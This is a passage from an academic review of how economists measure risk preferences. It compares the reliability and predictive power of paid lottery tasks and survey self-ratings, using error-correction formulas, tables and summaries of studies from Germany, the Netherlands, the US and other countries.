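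The 0.80 is probably too high, because people completed the tasks in the same wave. A passing mood could make two tasks agree that day, but it counts as error when people repeat the tasks a year later. The tasks in the panels also have more in common than those in Basel and Berlin, because most of them concern money.

A large gap remains between tasks and self-ratings after allowing for measurement error. When Frey and colleagues corrected their own correlations, all of them rose, but the tasks also remained clearly separate from the self-reports. They warn that the correction is untrustworthy for the least reliable tasks, because dividing by a very small number can inflate a correlation enormously.

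### Does paying people change their answers?

Most economists expect real payments to make people choose more carefully. If they do, unpaid choices should differ from paid ones, or at least be noisier. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, tested this online with 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 415 students. Everyone completed Holt and Laury's list, Eckel and Grossman's choice among six lotteries, Gneezy and Potters' investment task, and a short series of choices in which the sure amount depends on the previous answer. A random half of each group received only a fixed fee. The others also received the outcome of one of their choices, worth up to 60 euros for investors and 15 euros for students.

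Average risk-taking didn't differ significantly between paid and unpaid participants in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Holt and Laury's task, where paid students and paid professionals were about 0.27 standard deviations more risk averse. Hackethal and colleagues then invited the students back six months later and swapped the payment conditions. Among the 213 who returned, payment made no significant difference in any of the four tasks.

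The study could have missed small effects. It had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations among private investors and 0.42 among professionals. It also provides no evidence about large stakes. Some earlier experiments, including Holt and Laury's, found that people were more risk averse when the money was real.

For prediction, whether payment reduces noise matters more than its effect on the average. Payment didn't significantly change how much people's choices varied, how often they gave extreme answers, or how many of them dropped out. In Holt and Laury's task, 23% of private investors and about 7% of the other two groups switched back and forth, and payment didn't reduce the share who did. Nor did payment make each person's choices more consistent across the four tasks. So at ordinary stakes, paying people doesn't seem to make lottery tasks better measures of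 a common trait.

Much larger payments might give different results. Participants in Basel and Berlin received a fixed 120 francs or 80 euros, and their choices in one randomly selected task could add or subtract at most 15 francs or 10 euros. Frey and colleagues accept that these sums may be too small to bring out people's actual preferences, but point out that the self-ratings agreed with each other even though pay did not depend on those answers.

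### Constructed preferences or a badly measured trait

One explanation for these findings is that everyone has a fairly stable willingness to take risks but the tasks measure it badly. Another is that people have no existing preference for most gambles and construct one when they see the options, using whatever the task draws their attention to. *Problem Gambling ‘Fuelled on the Fly’* describes experiments by Kusev and colleagues that support the second explanation. They examined a pattern from prospect theory, in which people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and do the reverse for losses. The pattern appeared when the sure amounts on offer were unevenly spaced around the lottery's average payoff, but not when they were evenly spaced.

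Random error alone can't produce a systematic effect like that. But people could have a stable trait and also respond to the spacing. If the spacing shifts everyone's choices by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same and the task can still predict who takes more risks in everyday life. If people construct their preferences during the task, this hurts prediction mainly when they differ in how they respond to the same format.

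The two views make different predictions about repeated measurement. If all tasks are noisy measures of one trait, a person's result in one task should predict their result in an equally reliable second task about as well as it predicts their result in the first task six months later. If people construct their preferences to suit each task, they may behave similarly when they repeat a task but differently in a new one. In Frey and colleagues' study, the retest correlation for behavioural tasks was 0.46 and the correlation between different tasks was 0.08, which is strong evidence against a single trait behind all of the tasks. In the panels, where the tasks are more alike, the corresponding correlations were 0.25 and 0.20, which fit a noisy common trait much better.

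Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers combine several measures, so a combined score should be more stable than its parts. This was true of R, but the factor combining the lottery tasks was not substantially more stable than the individual tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that this factor may capture a temporary state instead of a lasting trait. The retest included only 109 people, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

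The results suggest that self-ratings reflect a stable trait, along with separate attitudes to particular areas of life. For behavioural tasks, both explanations are probably partly right: noise obscures something that similar lottery tasks share, but people also approach very different tasks in different ways. Even a perfectly reliable lottery task would probably not measure the same thing as the SOEP question.

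Where noise is the main problem, researchers should repeat their tasks and average the results. Where people construct their preferences, averaging a dozen unrelated tasks will help little, and a single task that resembles the decision in question may predict it better. Zhou and Hey go further, recommending that researchers measure risk aversion within the very decision they want to explain. That works for fitting a model to choices people have already made, but not for forecasting a decision.

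## How much of the weak link is measurement error?

In the household panels, random error made up about three quarters of the variation in behavioural tasks and about 40% in self-ratings. This error makes any real link between preferences and behaviour look weaker than it is. Researchers can estimate how much weaker if they know how reliable their measures are.

### The attenuation formula

Suppose that a person's score X on a lottery task is the sum of their true preference T and an error E. Their recorded behaviour Y is the sum of their true behaviour B and an error F. If the errors are random, they are unrelated to T, to B and to each other, so X and Y vary together only because T and B do:

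Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, B)

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Error leaves the covariance unchanged but spreads out the scores, so the correlation falls. Reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T, which means that the standard deviation of T is √reliability times that of X. The same holds for B and Y. Substituting these gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the outcome)

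Suppose the true correlation between risk preference and some behaviour is 0.30, and researchers record the behaviour with a reliability of 0.9. The table shows the correlation they should expect to observe and the number of people they need for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Measure | Reliability | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free measure | 1.00 | 0.28 | about 100 |
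| Self-rating | 0.61 | 0.22 | about 160 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.14 | about 390 |

The number of people needed to detect the link is inversely proportional to the measure's reliability, so the task always requires about 2.4 times as many as the self-rating. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study would need about 1,400 people for the self-rating and 3,500 for the task. If it were 0.30, a study with as few people per measure as Charness and colleagues had would detect the link about nine times in ten with the self-rating, but only a little more than half the time with the task.

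Measurement error in a risk measure shrinks regression slopes more than correlations. It multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, but it multiplies a slope by the reliability itself, because a slope is the covariance divided by the measure's variance. With a reliability of 0.5, a correlation falls by about 30% and a slope falls by half.

In *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021) found enough measurement error in paid tasks to roughly halve the slope. They collected 16 datasets in which between 61 and 208 people had done the same task twice in one session. The four types of task included Holt and Laury's list and the bomb task. Error accounted for about half of the variance in all 16 datasets. The coarseness of the scales hardly mattered, so a list with more rows wouldn't have helped much.

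A reliability of 0.5 is twice the estimate from the panels. People who repeat a task within the hour are in the same mood and may remember what they chose, and both make the task look more reliable. Many participants in these experiments may also have been more used to such tasks than the average member of a household panel. The lower figure is probably more relevant for predicting what people do over several years, because a preference that lasts only an afternoon helps little with that.

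### Using a second measurement

Researchers who have measured the same preference twice can remove the effect of random error without knowing the reliability in advance. Suppose that each extra point of true willingness to take risks raises the chance of holding shares by 4 percentage points. People rate themselves in two interviews, and each rating has a reliability of 0.5. The correction then works as follows:

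1. Compare people by their second rating. Those who score one point higher are only 2 percentage points more likely to hold shares, because half of that one-point difference is error.
2. Compare the same people's first ratings. Those who score one point higher the second time scored only half a point higher the first time, on average. The errors in the two ratings are unrelated, so this half point reflects a real difference in preference.
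3. Divide the difference in shareholding by the real difference in preference: 2 / 0.5 = 4 percentage points per point, which is the true effect.

Economists call the second rating an instrument for the first. The first could also serve as an instrument for the second, and with real data the two estimates would differ slightly. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) proposed combining the two estimates. Their method enters each person in the data twice, once with each rating as the instrument, and adjusts the standard errors for the repetition. They applied their techniques to repeated paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. Bokern and colleagues report that, among 819 of these students, the correlations between three paid tasks and the general risk question ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71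 after it.

The method assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If someone is in a reckless mood during both, or remembers the first answer and repeats it, the two scores will agree for reasons other than a lasting preference. The half point in step 2 will then be too large and the corrected effect too small. Leaving more time between the measurements reduces this problem, but then any real change in preference counts as error.

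The correction does little to make a result statistically significant. In the example, it doubles the estimated effect but also roughly doubles the standard error, so their ratio hardly changes. When Perez and colleagues simulated 100,000 samples, Gillen and colleagues' method removed almost all of the bias, but with 100 or 200 people many real effects were still not statistically significant. Most of these failures disappeared with 500 people and nearly all with 1,000. Detecting a weaker link than the one they simulated would require a larger sample.

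### Before and after correction in large samples

The larger Dutch study repeated most of its measures so that Bokern and colleagues could make this correction. The next table shows how the correction affected some of the correlations between measures.

| Pair of measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General and finance questions | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Lottery list in Holt and Laury's style, list of sure amounts | 0.29 | 0.60 |
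| Early-or-late payment task, list of sure amounts | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| General question, list in Holt and Laury's style | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Health question, list in Holt and Laury's style | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Measurement error explains much of the disagreement between lottery lists, but even after correcting for it, the general question and the lists share only about 15% of their variation. Bokern and colleagues also report a corrected figure of 0.88 for two lottery lists, up from 0.45. Participants completed one of those lists only once, so the researchers could correct only for error in the other. According to the attenuation formula, that correction should raise 0.45 to about 0.63. The 0.88 appears to be a regression slope, which isn't comparable with the corrected correlations.

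The ratios of the correlations before and after correction imply a reliability of about 0.7 for both the general question and the task with early and late payments, and 0.5 for the two repeated lottery lists. The payment task predicts less well than the general question even though the two are about equally reliable, which suggests that error isn't the main reason paid tasks predict so little. After correction, a score one standard deviation higher on the general question is associated with a self-employment rate 8 percentage points higher, compared with about 2 points for the payment task and the two lists.

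Multiplying these estimates by the reliabilities gives rough uncorrected values of about 5.5 points for the general question and between 1 and 1.5 for the tasks. So the correction increased the difference between the question and the tasks. Bokern and colleagues similarly found that, across the behaviours they studied, the correction increased estimates mainly where the link was already significant and didn't change which links were significant.

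The comparison is somewhat biased against the tasks, because participants completed both versions of each task in the same survey wave but answered the risk questions once in each wave. A mood or a misunderstanding that lasted through the session would therefore count as part of the preference measured by the tasks. If the real reliability of the lottery lists were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the corrected estimate for self-employment would double to about 4 points, which is still only half the estimate for the general question. The estimates for the lists are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 2 points.

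Bokern and colleagues describe a study of 11,418 Swedish twins as the closest to their own. The twin study used self-ratings and hypothetical lotteries but no paid tasks. About 500 of the twins answered the questions again roughly a year later, which gave reliabilities of 0.63 for the general question and 0.67 for the finance question. The researchers could use these estimates to correct the results for all the twins, so the others had to answer only once, which is much cheaper than repeating the whole survey.

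The correction substantially increased the estimated effects. Twins one standard deviation more willing to take risks, in general or in finance, were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to have run a business. Those more willing to take risks in general were about 4 points more likely to have smoked. The finance question did not predict smoking even after correction, just as in the SOEP. In the regression for how risky people's pension investments were, adding a risk measure could double the share of variation explained, but that share was low to begin with.

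### Fourteen days of tasks and diaries

Researchers can also reduce error directly by repeating a measure and averaging the results. If a task has reliability r, the average of k repetitions has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided the errors are independent. Seven repetitions would raise reliability from 0.25 to 0.70.

Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2025), in *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, tried this with 161 members of the general public over 14 days. On odd days, participants did a set of paid tasks, including Holt and Laury's list, the bomb task and Gneezy and Potters' investment task. On even days, they answered the SOEP questions and the DOSPERT scale. Each evening they also listed the decisions involving risk they had made that day, including risks they had decided to avoid. They described 3,392 activities, and four doctoral students in economics independently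 judged how risky these were.

Averaging made the measures far more reliable, as expected, but only slightly improved their agreement with each other and their ability to predict the diary entries. Crosetto and colleagues described external validity as "still abysmally low".

If the true link is weak, the attenuation formula predicts only a small improvement. Raising the reliability from 0.25 to 0.70 multiplies any correlation by about 1.7, which turns 0.05 into 0.08. The study is too small to measure such a link well, because with 161 people a correlation must be at least 0.22 to have an 80% chance of being detected. The diaries also cover a narrow range of behaviour. Participants reported about 1.5 risky decisions a day, mostly about health, driving, work and hobbies, and on average less than one financial decision in two weeks. The study therefore provides little evidence about shareholding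 or self-employment.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Averaging over many repetitions removes random error but not systematic error. A participant who misreads a list of lotteries today will probably misread it the same way next week. If so, the two scores will agree, and a correction for measurement error based on that agreement will count the misunderstanding as part of the participant's risk preference.

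Careless choices can bias scores in a particular direction. Someone who tosses a coin on each row of Holt and Laury's list will choose the safer option five times on average, which counts as slightly risk averse. If people in the SOEP lottery experiment had chosen at random between never switching and the switching points from 10 to 190 euros, about 70% would have appeared risk averse, because most of the sure amounts on the list were below the lottery's average payoff of 150 euros. The actual share was 78%. Participants' choices correlated with their self-ratings, so they weren't all choosing at random, but the 78% is weaker evidence of caution than it seems.

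This matters for prediction because some people make more mistakes than others. If people who are bad with numbers make more errors on a list where errors look like caution, and also own fewer shares, the task will seem to show that risk aversion keeps people out of the stock market, even if it doesn't. On a list where errors look like boldness, their mistakes could hide a real link. Unlike random error, which can only weaken a correlation, systematic error can also create or reverse one.

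For example, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 estimates of the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion from 30 studies. Some studies had found that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse, and others that they were more risk averse. Overall, there was no credible association. The correlations in individual studies depended on whether the layout of the task made random choices look risk averse or risk seeking. According to Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues, random choices look risk seeking in most tasks, whereas in the SOEP list they look risk averse.

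In *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues recommend combining a balanced set of choices with a statistical model that allows some people to choose more noisily than others. This reduced the bias in an experiment with people from a wide range of backgrounds. Having everyone do the same unbalanced task twice would not have reduced it.

Confusion may also affect how people respond to practice. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari make choices before and after 24 unpaid practice rounds, in which they rolled dice and wrote down what they would have won. In the tasks with lists of choices, students who wrote down wrong results were more likely to become more risk averse afterwards. The tasks where they picked one lottery showed no such pattern. Only about 40 students did each task correctly, so the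 evidence is suggestive at best.

Some of the clearest evidence that lottery tasks have problems of their own comes from using them to predict other lottery choices, which removes the complications of everyday life. In two online experiments published in 2023, each with about 400 people, participants did Holt and Laury's list and Gneezy and Potters' investment task. The researcher then used each person's estimated ρ to predict their choices between 32 other pairs of lotteries. Both tasks predicted 67% to 70% of the choices correctly, compared with 65% from assuming that everyone was risk neutral. Eckel and Grossman's task, which was used only in the second experiment, predicted 61%.

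Many participants seem to have been confused. About 30% switched back and forth in Holt and Laury's list, and most chose the wrong allocation in extra tasks where every risk-averse person should have chosen the same one. But excluding people who switched back and forth, or who chose a plainly worse lottery, hardly improved the predictions. Either these checks miss much of the confusion, or people who understand the tasks also choose inconsistently.

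Understanding seems to matter more in the larger Dutch study. In the full sample, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the Holt and Laury-style list were 2 percentage points more likely to have investments. Among the 1,114 who passed every check and rated the instructions as completely clear, they were 10 points more likely. The finance question's figure for this smaller group was 13 points, so most of the gap between the two measures would close for this behaviour. However, the full-sample regressions held income and wealth constant, while the notes to the smaller group's regressions don't list either as a control. Wealthier people may take more risk in the task and are more likely to have investments, so part of the increase could come from this difference in controls.

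### What an error-free measure could predict

The next table estimates how strong some of the links with behaviour from earlier sections would be without measurement error, using the attenuation formula in reverse as in the earlier comparison between types of measure. The estimates use the reliabilities from the panels and an outcome reliability of 0.9.

| Measure and behaviour | Observed correlation | Without random error | Variation explained, before and after |
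|---|---|---|---|
| General question, smoking | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.6% → 1.2% |
| General question, self-employment | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.8% → 1.5% |
| Career question, self-employment | 0.13 | 0.18 | 1.7% → 3.1% |
| Finance question, shareholding | 0.25 | 0.34 | 6% → 11% |
| Holt and Laury's task, smoking | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.3% → 1.1% |

These figures are approximate because most of the observed correlations come from regressions with control variables. For smoking, random error could explain the whole difference between the paid task and the general question, although the two correlations come from different countries. For self-employment, random error can't explain the whole difference in the Dutch results unless the tasks there were much noisier than even the panels suggest.

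Removing measurement error roughly doubles the share of variation that self-ratings explain and could quadruple the share that tasks explain. Even so, an error-free version of the finance question would leave almost 90% of the variation in shareholding unexplained, and at least 96% would remain unexplained for the other links in the table. The yes-or-no outcomes account for part of this because they limit how high a correlation can be, but most of it must come from other influences on behaviour or from measures that capture the wrong thing. Bagaïni and colleagues' finding that reliability explains less than 1% of the differences in how well measures agree supports this conclusion.

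The corrected figures describe how strongly people's underlying preferences are related to their behaviour, not how well their answers predict it. If a bank has asked each customer about financial risk only once, the correlation is still 0.25. Asking again and averaging the two answers would raise it to about 0.28.

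## What does a survey answer about risk actually measure?

In the larger Dutch study, people's answers to the general risk question and their choices in lottery lists shared only about 15% of their variation, even after Bokern and colleagues corrected for measurement error. The rest of the variation in the answers must reflect something that lottery lists don't measure. This matters to an economist who uses the question as a cheaper substitute for a paid lottery task, but not to a bank that only wants a forecast.

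### How researchers validate a question

Economists usually justify this substitution by experimental validation. They ask people a survey question, give the same people a paid task, and adopt the question if the answers correlate with their choices in the task. Dohmen and colleagues did this for the SOEP question with their lottery experiment. *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to six preferences: risk, patience, trust, altruism, willingness to return favours, and willingness to punish unfair behaviour.

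The researchers recruited 409 students at the University of Bonn, who came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. The students answered the survey questions on risk in one session and did the paid risk tasks in the other, so they couldn't easily match their answers to their choices. The tasks were two lists of choices between a 50% chance of a prize and a sure amount that rose from one choice to the next. The researchers asked 188 survey questions in all. For each preference, they tried combinations of questions and kept the combination that best predicted the paid choices. For risk, they selected a hypothetical version of the lottery list and the SOEP's general risk question.

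*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which put a version of this module to about 80,000 people in 76 countries, mostly through the 2012 Gallup World Poll. Falk and colleagues replaced the long hypothetical list with a short series of choices, each depending on the previous answer, and combined it with the general question into a single score. The weights in that score come from regressions on data from a few hundred students in Bonn, and the same weights are used in all 76 countries. Falk and colleagues found that preferences vary more within countries than between them, and that they are related to people's saving and job choices.

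### Why a validated question can mislead

Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, object that a correlation with paid choices isn't enough to make a question a good substitute for them. Their argument relies on the fact that correlation is not transitive: if a correlates with b and a correlates with c, it doesn't follow that b correlates with c in the same direction. Suppose that u, v and w are unrelated to each other and vary equally, and that:

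a = u + v

b = v + w

c = u − w

The correlation between a and b is 0.5, because they share v, which makes up half the variance of each. The correlation between a and c is also 0.5, because they share u. But b and c share only w, which raises b and lowers c, so their correlation is −0.5.

For example, suppose a person's choices in a paid lottery task and their self-rating both reflect their appetite for risk, but the lottery choices also reflect ease with numbers and the self-rating also reflects a wish to seem daring. If ease with numbers goes with more schooling and a wish to seem daring goes with less, risk-takers can appear better educated than other people when measured by the lottery task, and less educated when measured by self-rating. The self-rating would still easily pass experimental validation if its correlation with the paid choices were 0.5, which is far higher than researchers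 usually find.

A higher correlation gives more protection, but not much. If paid choices have a correlation of r with the rating and s with an outcome, the correlation between the rating and the outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If the rating correlates with the paid choices at r = 0.9, and the paid choices correlate with the outcome at s = 0.22, the rating's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.63. Chapman and colleagues give an example at the bottom of this range, where the rating is as strongly correlated with the outcome as the paid choices are, but with the wrong sign. With the r of 0.32 from the Bonn students and an s of 0.1, the range is −0.91 to 0.97, so validation rules out almost nothing. The rating's correlation with the outcome is guaranteed to have the right sign only if r² + s² is greater than 1.

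These are worst cases. To reach the bottom of the range, everything in the rating that is unrelated to paid choices would have to track the outcome as closely as is mathematically possible, and real ratings contain many other things. The argument also doesn't affect directly observed results, such as Dohmen and colleagues' finding that people with higher ratings are more likely to smoke. But it doesn't follow that people who take more risk in a lottery are also more likely to smoke.

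### Evidence from 13,000 people

Chapman and colleagues combined 13,157 observations that they and others had collected between 2014 and 2021. The data include two representative American samples, British adults who had left school by 16, students at three North American universities and workers on an online platform. For their main analysis, they used 1,950 American adults who had completed both the paid tasks and the self-ratings twice. The repeated measurements let them correct for random error with Gillen and colleagues' method.

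The next table compares the correlation between the general risk question and paid risk choices in this sample with results from other studies, including two replications discussed below.

| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dohmen and colleagues | 450 German adults | 0.23 |
| Falk and colleagues | 382 students in Bonn | 0.32 |
| Vieider and colleagues | 2,939 students in 30 countries | 0.18 |
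| Kosfeld and colleagues | about 2,000 students in six countries | 0.23 |
| Bokern and colleagues | 4,282 Dutch workers | 0.23 (0.39 corrected for error) |
| Chapman and colleagues | 1,950 American adults | 0.12 (0.13 corrected for error) |

The Bonn figure is the highest of the uncorrected ones, probably in part because the researchers picked the best of many questions, and a question picked that way tends to have done well partly by luck. Suppose that 16 questions all had a true correlation of 0.22 with paid choices. In a sample of 382 students, chance would move each estimate by about 0.05, and the highest of the 16 would average about 0.31 if the errors were independent. The same students answered all the questions, so the errors wouldn't be fully independent and the actual inflation is probably smaller.

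The American figure is the lowest, and random error explains little of the difference. Chapman and colleagues estimate that error makes up only 25% of the variation in the paid measure and 18% in the rating. However, participants repeated the rating about 20 minutes later in the same survey, so these figures exclude any error that lasted through the session. The American sample also included many people who found the questions hard. In the combined American samples, the correlation was 0.18 among people who solved all three problems in a short arithmetic test designed to catch hasty answers, and 0.07 among those who solved none. This may partly explain why studies of students find higher correlations.

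More surprisingly, the risk rating correlated more strongly with paid altruism than with paid risk choices. In the altruism task, people decided how much of a sum to share with another participant. After correction for error, the rating's correlations were 0.19 with altruism, 0.15 with trust, 0.14 with punishment and 0.13 with risk. Chapman and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell which preference, if any, the rating measures.

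The finding that the risk rating is only weakly related to paid risk choices is much better supported than the finding that it is more closely related to altruism. The difference between the two correlations, 0.19 for altruism and 0.13 for paid risk choices, is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.05 if the two estimates are independent. The difference also depends on the choice of paid task. The 0.13 comes from a task in which people chose the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. When they chose the highest price they would pay for one, the correlation with the rating was also 0.19. In the Bonn data, the correlation between the rating and paid altruism was −0.03.

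### What the rating predicts once paid choices are known

Chapman and colleagues tested whether a self-rating is just a noisy version of a paid choice. If it were, it would have no link with gender, age or shareholding among people who make the same paid choices. They predicted the rating from people's characteristics, first without the paid measures and then with them. The figures below are in standard deviations of the rating. For age and cognitive ability, they compare people one standard deviation apart.

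| Characteristic | No paid measures | Paid risk choices held constant | All six paid preferences held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man instead of woman | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Higher cognitive ability | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Older | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Owns shares | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The links hardly change after controlling for paid risk choices. The link with shareholding isn't significant here, but it is in the two American samples combined, at 0.12 without the control and 0.13 with it. Links between the rating and health habits also stayed almost the same when Chapman and colleagues controlled for paid risk choices.

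These results are clear evidence against the idea that the rating is a paid choice plus noise. But they largely follow from the low correlation, so they add less to it than they may seem to. Holding a third variable constant changes the link between two others by roughly the product of its correlations with them. If paid risk choices have a correlation of 0.13 with the rating and 0.2 with some outcome, holding them constant changes the link between the rating and the outcome by only about 0.03. With the first correlation so low, the links in the table could hardly have changed much.

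Chapman and colleagues call everything in the rating that is unrelated to paid choices a "confounding factor". With this definition, they conclude that confounding explains nearly all of the rating's links with other characteristics. That is a problem for anyone using the rating in place of a lottery. It may be an advantage for prediction, because the rating contains information that a paid task would miss, but that depends on what the information is. Some of their other results suggest that it isn't all about risk.

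People in one of the American samples answered questions about 21 activities. As in Germany, smokers gave higher risk ratings than non-smokers, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But ratings were also 0.3 standard deviations higher among people who ate five portions of fruit and vegetables a day than among those who didn't, and the difference was 0.4 for people who exercised or donated blood. Nineteen of the 21 activities, including reading a newspaper and going to church, had significant positive links with the rating.

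Reading newspapers doesn't seem like a gamble, but active, sociable people may do more of everything and also see themselves as willing to take risks. Alternatively, some people may tend to say yes and choose high numbers whatever the question. In the main American sample, people who rated themselves higher on risk also rated themselves higher on impatience, altruism, trust, reciprocity and punishment, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. This habit would produce that pattern, but it can't explain the links in the Dutch study between answers to the general risk question and official records of savings, debts and self-employment. Being more active in general could still explain some of those links.

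### Zeros, fives and tens

Some people seem to simplify the 0-to-10 scale by choosing 0, 5 or 10. Chapman and colleagues found that Americans in the general population did this more than students, mainly because of the third of the sample with the lowest cognitive ability. They argue that this undermines one of the main attractions of self-ratings, their supposed ease. Someone who answers the general risk question carefully has to decide which risks it refers to, recall how they behave in each case and turn that into one number.

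A rounded answer can be a careful one, since anyone who sees themselves as average should choose 5. Someone picking numbers at random would also choose 0, 5 or 10 about 27% of the time, because these are 3 of the 11 options. The link between rounding and cognitive ability is a bigger concern, since cognitive ability is related to income, education and shareholding. If people who struggle with the scale use it differently, their ratings could be related to these outcomes for reasons unrelated to risk.

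Paid lists have the same weakness, so replacing the rating with one doesn't solve the problem. In earlier work by Chapman and colleagues, 41% of people with low cognitive ability gave similarly rounded answers in lists measuring risk tolerance, compared with about 30% of everyone else. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues found that mistakes in lottery tasks can also create false links between risk tolerance and cognitive ability.

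Differences in how people use the scale are especially a problem when comparing countries. Chapman and colleagues compared the British adults with older Americans who had no more than a high school education. Of the six preferences, only trust showed a significant difference in the same direction on both the self-rating and the paid task.

They also ranked 43 American states by average self-rating and by average paid choice, and found no significant correlation between the two rankings for risk. For example, people in the Upper Midwest rated themselves as cautious but chose fairly risky options. The accompanying maps make this comparison look more informative than it is, because the sample of 4,950 people has only a little over 100 per state on average, and many states have fewer. Chance alone would shift a typical state's average by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily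 hide any agreement if the true differences between states are small.

### Replications in other countries

In *Common components of risk and uncertainty attitudes across contexts and domains*, Vieider, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015) tested the SOEP questions on 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student completed 44 lists of choices between a lottery and sure amounts, and was paid real money based on one of those choices. Some lotteries involved gains and others losses, and the students knew the exact odds in only some of them. They answered the SOEP questions last, after questions about their background.

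For gains with known odds, the average correlation with the general question was 0.18. The correlation was positive in 27 countries and significant at the 10% level in 19. The average correlation with the finance question was similar, at 0.17. For losses with known odds, the averages were only 0.09 for the general question and 0.04 for the finance question.

The data provide little evidence that the general question works better in one country than in another. The correlations for gains ranged from −0.06 in South Africa to 0.39 in Malaysia, but most countries had fewer than 100 participants. The standard deviation of the 30 correlations is 0.11, and chance alone would produce about 0.10 if the true correlation were the same everywhere.

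Vieider and colleagues also compared the countries' averages. In countries where students made more cautious choices, they also tended to give more cautious answers to the finance question, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation for the general question was 0.26, which is not significant with 30 countries. These results give some support to using survey answers to compare countries, but the support is stronger for a question about finance than for the general question used in the Global Preference Survey.

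Most of the measures in the study were positively correlated with each other, which Vieider and colleagues take as evidence of one underlying risk preference. A single preference could explain these correlations, but so could several overlapping influences. In the earlier algebra, if c is u + w instead of u − w, then a, b and c all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, yet no component is common to all three.

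The most direct replication of the Bonn study is by Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*. They repeated the paid tasks with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States, adjusted the payments for local prices, and added questions to check that participants understood the tasks. They also asked 120 survey questions, most from the original study.

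When they pooled their data with the Bonn data, the general risk question correlated at 0.23 with paid risk choices and only 0.06 with paid altruism. For all six preferences, the self-rating had its highest correlation with the paid task it was meant to match. This contradicts Chapman and colleagues' most surprising result. The two studies used different samples and different altruism tasks. The students gave money to a charity, while the Americans gave it to another participant.

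The link was still weaker than in Bonn. In four of the five new countries, the 95% confidence interval for the general risk question excluded the original German estimate. The best self-rating also varied by country when Kosfeld and colleagues repeated the original selection procedure. A question about risks in traffic performed better than the general one in Iran and the United States, as did a question comparing oneself with others in Colombia. Falk and colleagues might therefore have chosen the traffic question for their survey of 80,000 people if they had validated it in California instead of Bonn.

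The hypothetical lottery list was much more consistent, and was the best predictor of paid risk choices in every country. Together with differences between countries, it accounted for 19% of the variation in those choices, compared with about 10% for the general question. Once the regression included the hypothetical list, it made little difference which self-rating the researchers added.

### Separate dimensions or separate formats?

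Kosfeld and colleagues then used principal components analysis to see which measures group together. The paid lottery lists and their hypothetical versions formed one group, and the self-ratings formed others. Paid risk choices grouped with paid choices about patience before they grouped with self-ratings of risk. The researchers conclude that choices and self-ratings capture distinct dimensions of the same preference, much as Frey and colleagues found for risk.

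Question format could explain part of this. A hypothetical lottery list looks almost exactly like a paid one, and the patience task was also a list of choices between a fixed amount and a rising one. Someone who tends to switch near the middle of any list will give similar answers in all three. Self-ratings also share a format, which would tend to group them together too. The method Kosfeld and colleagues used makes the components uncorrelated whatever the data look like, so the lack of correlation isn't evidence that the components are distinct.

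The low correlations between the two kinds of measure are better evidence that they differ. One plausible difference is that lottery tasks usually state the odds, while people rarely know the odds of losing a job or having an accident. Chapman and colleagues found that the risk rating had a correlation of 0.19 with choices about an urn with unknown contents, compared with 0.11 for an urn with known contents. But in Vieider and colleagues' data, the general question was no more closely related to choices about gains when the odds were unknown than when they were known, so unknown odds are unlikely to be the main explanation.

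### What people think about when they answer

Another way to find out what the answers mean is to ask people how they arrived at them. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) did this in *How people know their risk preference*, with 3,493 Germans in two long-running surveys. After respondents rated their general willingness to take risks, the researchers asked them to write or say which experiences or behaviours they had thought about. They also asked them to list the biggest risks they had taken in the past 12 months. About 72% gave enough detail for the researchers to classify their answers.

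| Area | Mentions when explaining the rating | Mentions in both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, including buying a home | 418 | 771 |
| Relationships, including moving | 399 | 760 |
| Traffic | 332 | 645 |
| Career | 321 | 612 |
| Sports | 233 | 414 |
| Health | 136 | 371 |
| Gambling | 59 | 119 |

People mostly described things they had chosen to do that could have had serious, visible consequences. They rarely mentioned slow dangers such as smoking, which came up 7 times in both answers combined, compared with 116 times for surgery. Of those who mentioned a risk that the researchers could classify, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% one they had avoided. Most respondents said they had thought about their own experiences and behaviour, and only a minority had compared themselves with other people.

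Arslan and colleagues argue that people judge themselves much as they would judge someone else, except that they know more about the circumstances. An observer may think someone bold for quitting a job, but the person who quit knows whether they had another offer or were about to be fired. Whereas a lottery task records one small decision, people rating themselves can draw on years of large decisions.

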